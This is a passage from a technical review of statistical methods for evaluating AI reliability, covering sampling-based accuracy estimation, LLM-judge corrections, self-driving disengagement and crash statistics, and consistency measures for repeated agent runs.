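The correction requires a known, non-zero chance of selection for every input. Complaints and user reports don't provide this. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) shows the problem using conversations in which users had rated every response. When the sample contained disproportionately many responses that users had rejected, the estimates stayed biased however many labels the experimenters added. The 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time, because more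 labels only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

### Cross-entropy sampling

Cross-entropy sampling (CES), developed by Li, Cao and colleagues, is meant to choose a small sample that resembles the full set of recorded inputs, rather than to look for mistakes. It uses the outputs of the neurons in the network's last hidden layer, just before the layer that produces the scores. For each neuron, it divides the range of outputs into 20 sections and counts how many inputs fall into each.

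The program starts with 30 random inputs. It then draws 300 random groups of five and adds the group that brings the sample's counts closest to those of the full set, repeating this until the budget runs out. Closeness is the cross-entropy, averaged over the *m* neurons:

−(1/*m*) Σ_i Σ_s P_all,i(*s*) log P_sample,i(*s*)

where P_all,i(*s*) and P_sample,i(*s*) are the shares of inputs for which neuron *i*'s output falls in section *s*. The estimate is simply the share of wrong answers in the sample.

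Li and colleagues tested CES in 20 experiments on handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs and the steering of a self-driving car, most using 35 to 180 labels. The variance of its estimates was 38% to 71% of that of random sampling, so it needed about half as many labels for the same precision. CES helped least with the most accurate network, which was right 98.7% of the time.

They also tried grouping inputs by confidence. With properly trained digit networks, this worked better than CES, and the variance was 20% to 38% of random sampling's. They then trained networks on data in which the labels of two digits, such as 8 and 0, had been swapped. These networks made confident mistakes, and the variance rose to 2.9 to 3.8 times that of random sampling.

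Li and colleagues' argument that the CES estimate is unbiased assumes that the sample matches the full set, but a small sample can match it only roughly. CES picks the best-matching group instead of drawing inputs with known probabilities, so it can't correct for any mismatch.

### DeepEST

Guerriero and colleagues designed DeepEST to expose many mistakes and estimate accuracy from the same labels. It uses a score for how doubtful each input is, which can be based on low confidence, on "surprise" (how far the network's internal outputs are from those it produced in training), or on both.

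The first input is random. After that, DeepEST makes 80% of its selections among inputs whose score passes a threshold, favouring the most doubtful, and 20% at random from everything left. At each step it estimates the failure rate as

z_k = (1/*N*) · (mistakes found so far + y_i / q_i)

where y_i is 1 if the new answer is wrong and q_i was its chance of selection. The final estimate is the average over all steps.

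The table gives the average number of mistakes found with 200 labels, over 30 repetitions. The figure in brackets is the mean squared error of the accuracy estimate relative to that of random sampling, calculated from the published ratios. A value below 1 means a smaller error than random sampling.

| Data and true accuracy | Random | CES | DeepEST, confidence | DeepEST, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
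| MNIST, 99.1% | 1.9 (1) | 2.2 (1.1) | 44.6 (1.2) | 11.9 (0.13) |
| MNIST, 98.7% | 2.8 (1) | 2.0 (0.4) | 65.1 (1.6) | 24.1 (0.06) |
| CIFAR-10, 93.6% | 12.6 (1) | 13.0 (1.1) | 85.0 (7.2) | 24.9 (2.0) |
| CIFAR-10, 80.7% | 37.9 (1) | 33.8 (1.0) | 106.1 (1.6) | 70.8 (0.36) |
| CIFAR-100, 70.5% | 57.3 (1) | 55.8 (1.2) | 131.2 (3.3) | 108.7 (1.5) |

Guerriero and colleagues summarise the gain over random sampling as 5 to 30 times more mistakes found. That holds for the confidence version on accurate networks, but the gain was only 2.3-fold on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. The confidence version estimated accuracy less precisely than random sampling in all five cases, while the combined version was more precise in three and less precise in two. CES showed no consistent advantage here, unlike in the 2019 experiments. With 30 repetitions, however, ratios between about one half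 and two can arise by chance.

The imprecision probably comes from confident mistakes. DeepEST can select these only at random, with a chance of about 0.2/*N* each per step. When it selects one, y_i / q_i is 5*N*, which raises that step's estimate by 5 and the average over 200 steps by 0.025. If the network's true failure rate is below 0.01, a single such mistake adds more than twice that rate to the estimate.

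### The DeepSample family

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared random sampling, CES and DeepEST with five new methods. The new methods group inputs, set their chances of selection, or do both, using either confidence or one of several measures of how unusual an input is. The table shows the average number of mistakes each method exposed with 200 labels, with confidence as the score for the methods that need one.

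| Method | How it selects | How it estimates | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Equal chances | Share of mistakes | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| CES | Matches the full set | Share of mistakes | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| GBS | Next label from the group that most reduces the variance | Weighted average of groups | 28.2 | 68.4 | 86.2 |
| SSRS | Neyman allocation, using the spread of scores | Weighted average of groups | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
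| SUPS | Chance proportional to doubt | Hansen-Hurwitz | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| RHC-S | Splits inputs at random, then picks one per part by doubt | Reweighted for each part | 70.6 | 106.0 | 142.3 |
| 2-UPS | Picks a group by total doubt, then an input at random | Hansen-Hurwitz | 69.5 | 108.9 | 141.5 |
| DeepEST | Adaptive, as above | Average over steps | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

The full comparison covered nine classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles, with budgets of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels. SSRS was among the three most precise methods in 22 of 24 comparisons. SUPS and RHC-S offered the best compromise between precision and exposing mistakes.

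DeepEST and 2-UPS gave the worst estimates. In some cases, 2-UPS was more precise with 50 labels than with 800, because a few mistakes made with high confidence badly distorted the estimate. SUPS and CES each showed the same reversal once on CIFAR-100. GBS became unstable in the steering tests. Random sampling exposed few mistakes, but its precision improved most steadily with more labels and was among the best three in half the comparisons. Guerriero and colleagues write that CES and DeepEST never reached the top three for precision, but their own rankings put CES first for the steering networks.

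Most differences in precision were not statistically significant. The classifiers' accuracies ranged from 57% to 95%, so the results may not apply to systems that rarely fail. For a release decision, SSRS or plain random sampling is the safer choice. SUPS makes more sense for a team that will retrain the model on the mistakes it finds.

### Estimating accuracy without new labels

Some methods use only labels that developers had before release. The simplest uses the model's average confidence on new inputs as the estimate of its accuracy. Another subtracts any drop in average confidence from the accuracy on the old labelled data. A third, average thresholded confidence, chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of old inputs above it equals the old accuracy. If the model was 90% accurate on the old inputs and its confidence was above 0.62 on 90% of them, the threshold is 0.62. If its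 confidence is above 0.62 on only 82% of new inputs, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

All three methods fail when the link between confidence and correctness changes. On Kalita and Singh's noisy photographs, the simplest method would have overstated accuracy by 38 points. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an earlier finding that such estimates also get worse under natural shifts.

Unequal class sizes cause another problem, because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) correct confidence separately for each class and combine several kinds of confidence score. Their tool, MOVAL, estimated performance with 43% less error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. It can also estimate measures such as sensitivity,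 the share of real cases a model detects, which matters when a model could reach high accuracy by calling every scan healthy. But MOVAL still learns its corrections from old data, and its designers mainly consider changes in how images are taken, such as a different scanner.

Testers can use agreement between models instead of confidence. Several models vote on each input, and the tested model counts as wrong when it disagrees with the majority. Like the shift monitor D3M, this method fails when all the models make the same mistakes.

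*Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, by Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023), shows that an accuracy estimate made without labels can be badly wrong. The researchers swapped the correct labels of 2 and 7 partway through a test on handwritten digits. True accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.70, but the estimate from SelfChecker, a program that uses the network's internal outputs to check its answers, was still 0.87. This change is concept drift by the usual definition, because the same picture now has a different correct answer, though the researchers call it label shift.

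A second program did detect the change, estimating accuracy at 0.68. It checked each predicted digit against the digits allowed on the form it came from, so a 2 on a form for 1, 4 and 7 counted as an error. It would have missed a swap between 1 and 7, because that form allowed both. The low estimate triggered a round of 500 human labels, which put accuracy at 0.71. After three such rounds and retraining, accuracy reached 0.89. Using an automatic estimate to decide when to collect human labels is sensible, but an operator should also label a small random sample regularly in case the estimate misses a change.

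### Fewer labels for language models

Active testing applies unequal sampling to language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a second model, the surrogate, to predict which inputs the tested model would do badly on. They gave those inputs a higher chance of selection and reweighted the results. On four text-classification tasks with up to 400 labels, the median estimation error was 32% lower than with random sampling. The surrogate could be much smaller than the tested model.

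The method failed in one case, when the largest model was the surrogate on film reviews. Of the 45 reviews on which the tested model seemed to do worst, 75% were mislabeled. Removing 136 suspicious reviews solved the problem. Any method for finding a model's mistakes will also tend to find mistakes in the labels, so people should check those labels twice.

These tasks had a fixed set of answers. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that when models wrote free text, reweighting individual items did no better than random sampling. If the surrogate was confident in an answer but the tested model was not, that item was rarely selected but could dominate the estimate when it was, much as confident mistakes do in DeepEST.

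The alternative method has the surrogate answer each question ten times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning, so two wordings of one answer count as the same. It then sorts the questions into five groups by this measure and gives more labels to the groups where the surrogate was less consistent. On four sets of questions, this matched the precision of random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels. For example, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 randomly sampled ones. In one test, the method lowered the squared error by 16%, and the ideal allocation for the same groups lowered it by 17%, so better guesses about where to label would add little. The method needs answers that a program can check against a known solution, which rules out most open-ended writing.

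### Combining human labels with automatic judges

A language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but such a judge makes systematic errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the dilemma: a few human labels alone give a noisy estimate, and the judge alone gives a biased one. Prediction-powered inference combines the two:

estimate = average judge score on all answers + average of (human score − judge score) on the labelled answers

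The second term corrects for the judge's bias. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People grade a random 200 of these and pass 72%, while the judge passes 81% of the same 200. The estimate is 80% minus the 9-point gap, or 71%. If the judge wrongly passed 12% of the 200 and wrongly failed 3%, the standard error is about 2.7 points, compared with 3.2 for the human labels alone. Without the judge, it would take about 284 human labels to reach the same standard error.

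*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that extra judge scores make the estimate more precise without adding bias. But the gain is limited because the correction still depends on the human labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of prediction-powered inference also assume that testers choose which items to label without regard to earlier results. Combining them with an adaptive method such as DeepEST would therefore require one of the newer extensions.

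A weak judge can even make the estimate worse. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between two chatbot answers only 68.34% of the time. For an evenly split yes-or-no question, using a judge with that level of agreement in the simple formula would give a less precise estimate than using the human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when it is less useful. With the best weight and unlimited free judge scores, such a judge would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 13%.

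Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. This limit matters most for the newest models, since a developer testing the best model available has no better one to use as a judge.

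## Measuring failures over time in the field

A labelled sample shows how often one version of a system fails during one period of use. In the field, the system usually keeps running after a failure, engineers repair and update it, and the conditions around it change. Its failure rate may be quite different next year, so tracking the rate requires dated records of failures.

Measuring failures over time requires records of exposure, the amount of use in which the failures happened, because a count of failures alone doesn't show how reliable a system is. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, counted how often test cars in California left self-driving mode over two years. Waymo's cars did so 224 times in 2.7 million miles and Zoox's 58 times in 98,000 miles, so Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times as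 high.

### The SMART framework

*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong et al.) divides measuring reliability into five parts, whose initials spell SMART.

| Part | What engineers do | Example for a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Map the hardware, the software and their surroundings | Cameras, sign classifier, map, steering, roads |
| Metrics | Choose which events to count and how to measure exposure | Exits from self-driving mode per 1,000 miles |
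| Analysis of causes | Find out how the system fails and what makes failures likelier | Faulty sensors, objects missing from the training data |
| Reliability assessment | Fit a statistical model, estimate the failure rate and predict it | Whether exits are becoming rarer |
| Test planning | Decide how to collect informative data efficiently | How many miles to drive, and in what weather |

SMART organises the evaluation but doesn't produce a reliability figure. Hong and colleagues found no universal measure of reliability for single algorithms, but they consider the rate of failure events suitable for many complete systems. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses California's records to design road tests.

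The right statistical model depends on the kind of data. A chip that burns out fails once, so engineers record the time until it fails. A laser weakens gradually, so they record its decline. Software failures mostly recur. For example, a car that misreads one sign keeps driving and may misread another.

### A failure rate that changes

The usual model for recurring failures is a nonhomogeneous Poisson process. In a Poisson process, failures occur at random, and the number in one period doesn't affect the number in the next. "Nonhomogeneous" means that the failure rate λ(*t*) can change over time. The expected number of failures between times *s* and *t* is the area under the rate curve,

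Λ = ∫ λ(*u*) d*u*, from *s* to *t*

and the chance of exactly *d* failures in that period is Λ^*d* · exp(−Λ) / *d*!. If engineers expect two failures a month, the chance of a month with none is exp(−2), or 14%. One quiet month is therefore weak evidence that a system has improved.

A common formula for the rate is the power law,

λ(*t*) = (β/η) · (*t*/η)^(β − 1)

where η sets the scale. The rate falls over time if β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1, and rises if β is above 1. Suppose *t* is measured in thousands of miles, η is 1 and β is 0.5. The expected total after *t* thousand miles is then √*t*, so the first ten failures take about 100,000 miles and the next ten take another 300,000.

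Engineers call a falling failure rate "reliability growth." Models of reliability growth come from conventional software, where testers find faults and programmers remove them until hardly any remain. Hong and colleagues doubt that these models fully apply to AI, because a trained model may contain errors that nobody can remove. They cite a 1990 proposal to add two failure processes, one with a falling rate and one with a constant rate. For example, if fixable faults initially cause 0.08 failures per 1,000 miles and that rate halves every year, while unfixable faults cause a steady 0.02, the total rate starts at 0.10. It falls to 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03 over the next three years, but never drops below 0.02.

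Retraining can also make a model worse for a while. Pan and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which researchers attacked an image classifier and counted its mistakes as they retrained it. Its accuracy could fall and then recover, and a curve that allows only steady improvement would not show this temporary drop.

### Disengagements in California

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report every disengagement, meaning an exit from self-driving mode because the technology failed or because a person had to take over to drive safely. Either the car or the test driver can trigger a disengagement. Companies also report each car's monthly mileage and, since December 2017, have had to give the exact date of each disengagement. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes a public data repository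 that includes a cleaned version of these records.

Pan and colleagues used the repository's files to reanalyse 479 disengagements by four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. For company *m* in month *t*, their model is

N_mt ~ Poisson( exp(α_m + β_m *t*) · x_mt )

where N_mt is the number of disengagements and x_mt is the number of miles driven. The exponential is the rate per mile. It starts at a level set by α_m, and each month it is multiplied by exp(β_m). For Cruise, β is −0.072 and exp(−0.072) is 0.93, so its rate fell by about 7% a month.

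The mileage in the table comes from Hong, Min and colleagues, and the 95% ranges are calculated from the standard errors that Pan and colleagues published.

| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% range | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710,000 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5% to +1% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,279,000 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9% to −5% | 1.09 |
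| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −4% to +5% | 1.12 |

The last column measures how much the monthly counts vary beyond what a Poisson process would produce. In a Poisson process the variance equals the mean, so a company that expects nine disengagements a month should typically miss that figure by about three, the square root of nine. Real counts often vary more, for example because one software bug causes a cluster of disengagements. Pan and colleagues divided each month's squared deviation from the expected count by that count, added up the results, and divided the sum by the number of months minus two, the number of fitted parameters. The result, φ, is about 1 for a Poisson process. When it is higher, the ordinary standard errors are too small, and multiplying them by √φ corrects them.

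For Waymo, the estimated β is −0.021, with an ordinary standard error of 0.011. The 95% range runs from a fall of 4.2% a month to a rise of 0.1%, which looks like a slight improvement. Multiplying the standard error by √2.03 raises it to 0.016 and widens the range to between −5% and +1%, so the data are quite compatible with no improvement. Cruise's and Pony AI's rates fell so fast that their ranges stay below zero after the correction. Pan and colleagues conclude that, for Waymo, it was more honest to keep monitoring than to report progress.

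Hong, Min and colleagues had earlier reported improvement at Waymo as well as at Cruise and Pony AI. They modelled each car separately and allowed the rate to follow a curve. With their published parameters, Waymo's rate rises from about 0.08 per 1,000 miles to 0.09 and then falls to 0.06. A single monthly trend averages out the rise and fall, which may partly explain the disagreement. They also found hardly any difference between cars of the same company after adjusting for mileage, so Waymo's extra variation probably arose between months.

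Pony AI's improvement is less certain than its range suggests. In roughly the first 200 days, all its disengagements came from two cars that drove only about ten miles a day, so the starting rate, and therefore the steepness of the fall, depends heavily on those cars. Zoox drove too few miles for its flat trend to mean much.

Even a real fall in disengagements may not mean safer driving. Disengagement counts don't measure crashes, and a nervous test driver will disengage more often than a relaxed one. If a car does something dangerous and the driver doesn't react, the records omit it. Companies also changed their fleets and routes during the two years, and moving cars from busy streets to quiet ones would lower the rate without any change to the software. The records don't include speed or road type, so nobody can correct for this. They are seven to nine years old and cover cars with a person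 in the driver's seat, so they can't show how today's driverless cars perform.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

Crashes are a more direct measure of safety than disengagements, but the worst ones are rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If *R* is the chance of driving one mile without a death, the number of death-free miles needed for confidence *C* is

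*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

For 95% confidence, this gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same calculation gave about 3,000 failure-free tests for a failure rate of 0.001.

This is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for more demanding goals.

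| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to that of human drivers to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a rate 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

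They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. Improving the cars during the test makes their safety even harder to demonstrate, because the early miles were driven by an older version of the car.

The calculation ignores everything engineers know about a car before it is driven. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) presents a Bayesian method that includes this knowledge. Engineers rarely know enough to specify a complete prior distribution. As *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains, the method requires only a statement such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is below this value", plus a lower limit on the rate. It then uses the prior that gives the least confidence in the car among all those that fit these constraints.

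Suppose engineers have confidence θ that the death rate is at most ε, and want to show that it is at most *p*. With no deaths in *n* miles, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above *p*. The confidence after driving is then

θ exp(−ε*n*) / [ θ exp(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ) exp(−*pn*) ]

Suppose engineers are 90% sure before road testing that a car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. They then need about 69 million miles without a fatality to be 95% sure that the car's rate is no higher than the human rate. The 2019 paper compares this figure with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Engineers who start out 80% sure need 144 million miles, and those who start out 50% sure need 273 million, almost as many as Kalra and Paddock's figure.

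The method therefore relies less on driving and more on the evidence behind the starting confidence. Good evidence that a new car is probably a hundred times safer than a human driver would be hard to get. The method also becomes more demanding once someone dies. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a case with 43 deaths where the method needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as ordinary Bayesian priors would. The engineers' statement allows for a car so safe that 43 deaths would be practically impossible, and under that prior the deaths count heavily against the car. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, one of the researchers behind the reply still defended the method as more realistic than ignoring prior evidence, but accepted that strong claims remain hard to prove.

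### What driverless mileage shows so far

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in self-driving mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

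| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Chance can't explain gaps this large. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine, which is far below 58. Almost half of the 841 injury crashes avoided were collisions with other vehicles at junctions. Waymo had 15 of these, against an expected 404. Front-to-rear collisions fell much less, with 88 against an expected 169.

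The comparison with human drivers is less certain than the counts. Waymo raised the human injury figure on the assumption that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo also adjusted for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day. The human figure includes drunk and distracted drivers, which is right for measuring the effect on present-day roads but doesn't show how the cars compare with a careful driver. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and published the data for others to check.

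These results apply to city streets in places with little or no snowfall. Waymo left out motorways because its cars had driven too little on them, and Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that the cars use only roads the company has mapped in advance. The figures also combine many software versions, so they can't show whether the latest version is better or worse than the one before it.

These crash counts can't settle the question about deaths either. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. Even with no deaths, the distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum. Waymo says it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison, and it doesn't report deaths separately. Crash counts also leave out service failures that don't lead to a crash, such as a car that stops and blocks a road.

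### How errors spread between modules

A crash record covers the whole car, but engineers who want to fix the car need to know which part failed first. The parts of a car's perception system, called modules, depend on each other, so a mistake in one can cause mistakes in the others. For example, one module may find objects in the flat camera image, another may work out their position in space, and a third may locate the car itself.

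Pan and colleagues summarise a 2024 study led by Fenglian Pan that measured this in a driving simulator. The researchers injected errors into these three modules under different weather conditions and recorded the errors that followed. They modelled the error rate of module *m* as

λ_m(*t*) = λ_m⁰(*t*) + Σ λ_m,n(*t*), summed over the other modules *n*

The first term is the rate of errors that the module makes by itself. Each other term is the extra rate caused by recent errors in module *n*. This model fitted the data better than models that treated the modules as independent.

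Suppose the position module makes two errors an hour on its own, and the image module makes six. If each image error causes half a position error on average, engineers will record five position errors an hour. Someone who looked only at the position module might try to improve it, although fixing the image module would remove three of those five errors.

When modules tend to fail on the same frames, multiplying their separate reliabilities gives the wrong reliability for the whole system. Suppose a car's image module and position module are each wrong on 1% of frames, and the position module is wrong on 40% of the frames where the image module is wrong. Both are then wrong on 0.4% of frames, whereas multiplying 1% by 1% gives 0.01%. If the car can avoid a pedestrian as long as either module works, multiplication understates the failure rate by a factor of 40. If the car needs both modules,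 multiplication slightly overstates the failure rate, because both are right on 98.4% of frames rather than 98.0%.

### Missing records for language-model agents

The same models would work for language-model agents, whose errors can also spread from one step or agent to another, but the data is missing. Pan and colleagues found no public field record that links agents' failures to the amount and conditions of use. Collections of incident reports show what can go wrong, at any of the four levels from a faulty component to weak oversight, but not how often. Agent benchmarks mostly use simulated tasks or faults that researchers planted, so they can't show how often agents fail in real use either.

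Pan and colleagues want operators to define in advance what counts as a failure, such as an unsafe tool call or the use of outdated memory, and to log each failure with its severity and the corrective action. The log should also record the versions of the model and software, the tools, memory and permissions, any handoffs between agents, and how much the system was used, in task-hours or tool calls. Operators can protect sensitive content as long as enough remains to reconstruct what happened.

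The unit of exposure can change which agent looks more reliable. Suppose two agents each fail ten times, agent A over 1,000 hours and 200,000 tool calls, and agent B over 2,000 hours and 100,000 tool calls. Agent A failed twice as often per hour, but agent B failed twice as often per call. An operator who logs both hours and calls can choose the unit that suits the harm, such as tool calls when measuring accidental deletions.

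Version records matter because agents change often. Pan and colleagues would treat each change as a repair and compare the failure rate before and after it, including when an agent modifies itself. These comparisons need many hours of use. If an agent fails 12 times in 4,000 task-hours before an update and 6 times in 3,000 afterwards, its observed failure rate has dropped by a third. But even if the update had changed nothing, there would be a 28% chance that six or fewer of the 18 failures came after it.

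## Measuring consistency when a task is repeated

There are hardly any public records of how agents perform in the field, but testers can measure how consistent an agent is by giving it the same task several times. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's agent that approves a refund on three attempts and denies it on two, with the same customer and policy. Most agent benchmarks run each task only once, so they can't detect this kind of inconsistency.

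### Why the same request can get different answers

A language model's software usually picks each text fragment partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable fragment, so the same request should produce the same answer.

Even at temperature zero, a language model often gives different answers to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports an experiment in which a Qwen3 model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

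The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The differences inside a language model are usually far smaller, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they change which fragment the model chooses only when the top two scores are nearly equal.

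The order of additions changes because servers process several users' requests together, in a batch, and the software divides up the additions differently for large and small batches. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, because that affects the batch size. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because a chip's many cores finish at slightly different times, but when Thinking Machines repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical.

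Thinking Machines wrote software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a test on a smaller model, however, the faster of two deterministic versions took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for standard software. *LLM-42* (2026) attributes the variation to the same cause but proposes checking the fast calculation afterwards instead of rewriting it.

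An agent's answers can vary even when the server handles one request at a time. An agent sends its whole transcript to the model again at every step, so servers save time by storing intermediate results for text they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on 80 tasks that required tools. Repeated runs matched exactly in all ten configurations when storage was off. Turning it on changed one small model's behavior in 37.4% of tasks, compared with recalculating everything, and in 82.5% after the model was quantized to four bits per weight.

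A single changed fragment of output matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because it may be part of a command to a tool, and the tool's reply affects every later step. Average accuracy can hide these changes. On a set of school mathematics problems, using stored results changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable effect on overall accuracy.

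### At least one success, or success every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. For a task that an agent solves with probability *p*, with independent runs,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

Testers average these values over all tasks. A programmer who can test ten attempts at a program and keep one that works cares about pass@k. The owner of a refund service cares about pass^k, because nobody checks each decision before it reaches a customer.

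In an invented example, agent A always solves the same nine of ten tasks and never solves the tenth, while agent B solves each of the ten 90% of the time.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@5 | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| pass^5 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

Outcome consistency, a measure from Rabanser and colleagues, is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's probability of success on a task. It is 1 if the agent either always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. Running a task again helps agent B but not agent A, so a person has to do agent A's tenth task.

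Testers estimate *p* from a few runs, which makes an agent look more consistent than it is. If an agent succeeds in three runs out of five, squaring its success rate of 0.6 gives a pass^2 of 0.36. But only three of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the unbiased estimate is 0.30. Outcome consistency has the same bias. With five runs per task, agent B would score 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, and an agent that tossed a coin on every task would score 0.20 instead of zero. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

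A few successes in a row are also weak evidence that an agent is reliable on a single task. An agent that solves the task 55% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding in all of five runs. To have the same chance of succeeding in all of 20 runs, it would need a success rate of 86%.

### Twelve measures in four groups

Rabanser and colleagues derived four groups of measures for agents from how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous systems. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

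| Group | Measure | Formula or method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes | Average of (2*p* − 1)² |
| | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run into another |
| | Resources | exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of cost, time or calls divided by the mean |
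| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool faults divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool names |
| | Wording | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the expected calibration error |
| | Discrimination | AUROC |
| | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
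| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity in tasks where it broke one |

Suppose a coding agent reads a file, edits it and runs a test, but on a second run tests before editing. Both runs use the same types of action, so the agent scores 1 for action types. Two of the three steps are in different positions, so it scores 0.33 for order. If the standard deviation of an agent's cost is half the mean, it scores exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, for resources.

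The robustness measures compare averages, so new failures and new successes can cancel out.

The overall score is the average of three group scores:

R = (R_consistency + R_robustness + R_predictability) / 3

The consistency score weights outcomes, actions and resources equally, after averaging the two action measures. The robustness score is the average of its three measures, and the predictability score is the Brier measure alone.

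Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their average because severe violations are rare and averaging would hide them. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still appear excellent. They want operators to treat safety as a hard limit. However, their separate safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Because the score doesn't distinguish between these agents, operators should count severe violations directly.

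### What the tests of 15 models found

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Rabanser and colleagues used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. Each agent ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and also received five rewordings of each task. In another test, they injected tool faults with a probability of 0.2. After each agent finished, they asked it how confident it was, and they had a language model look for broken rules.

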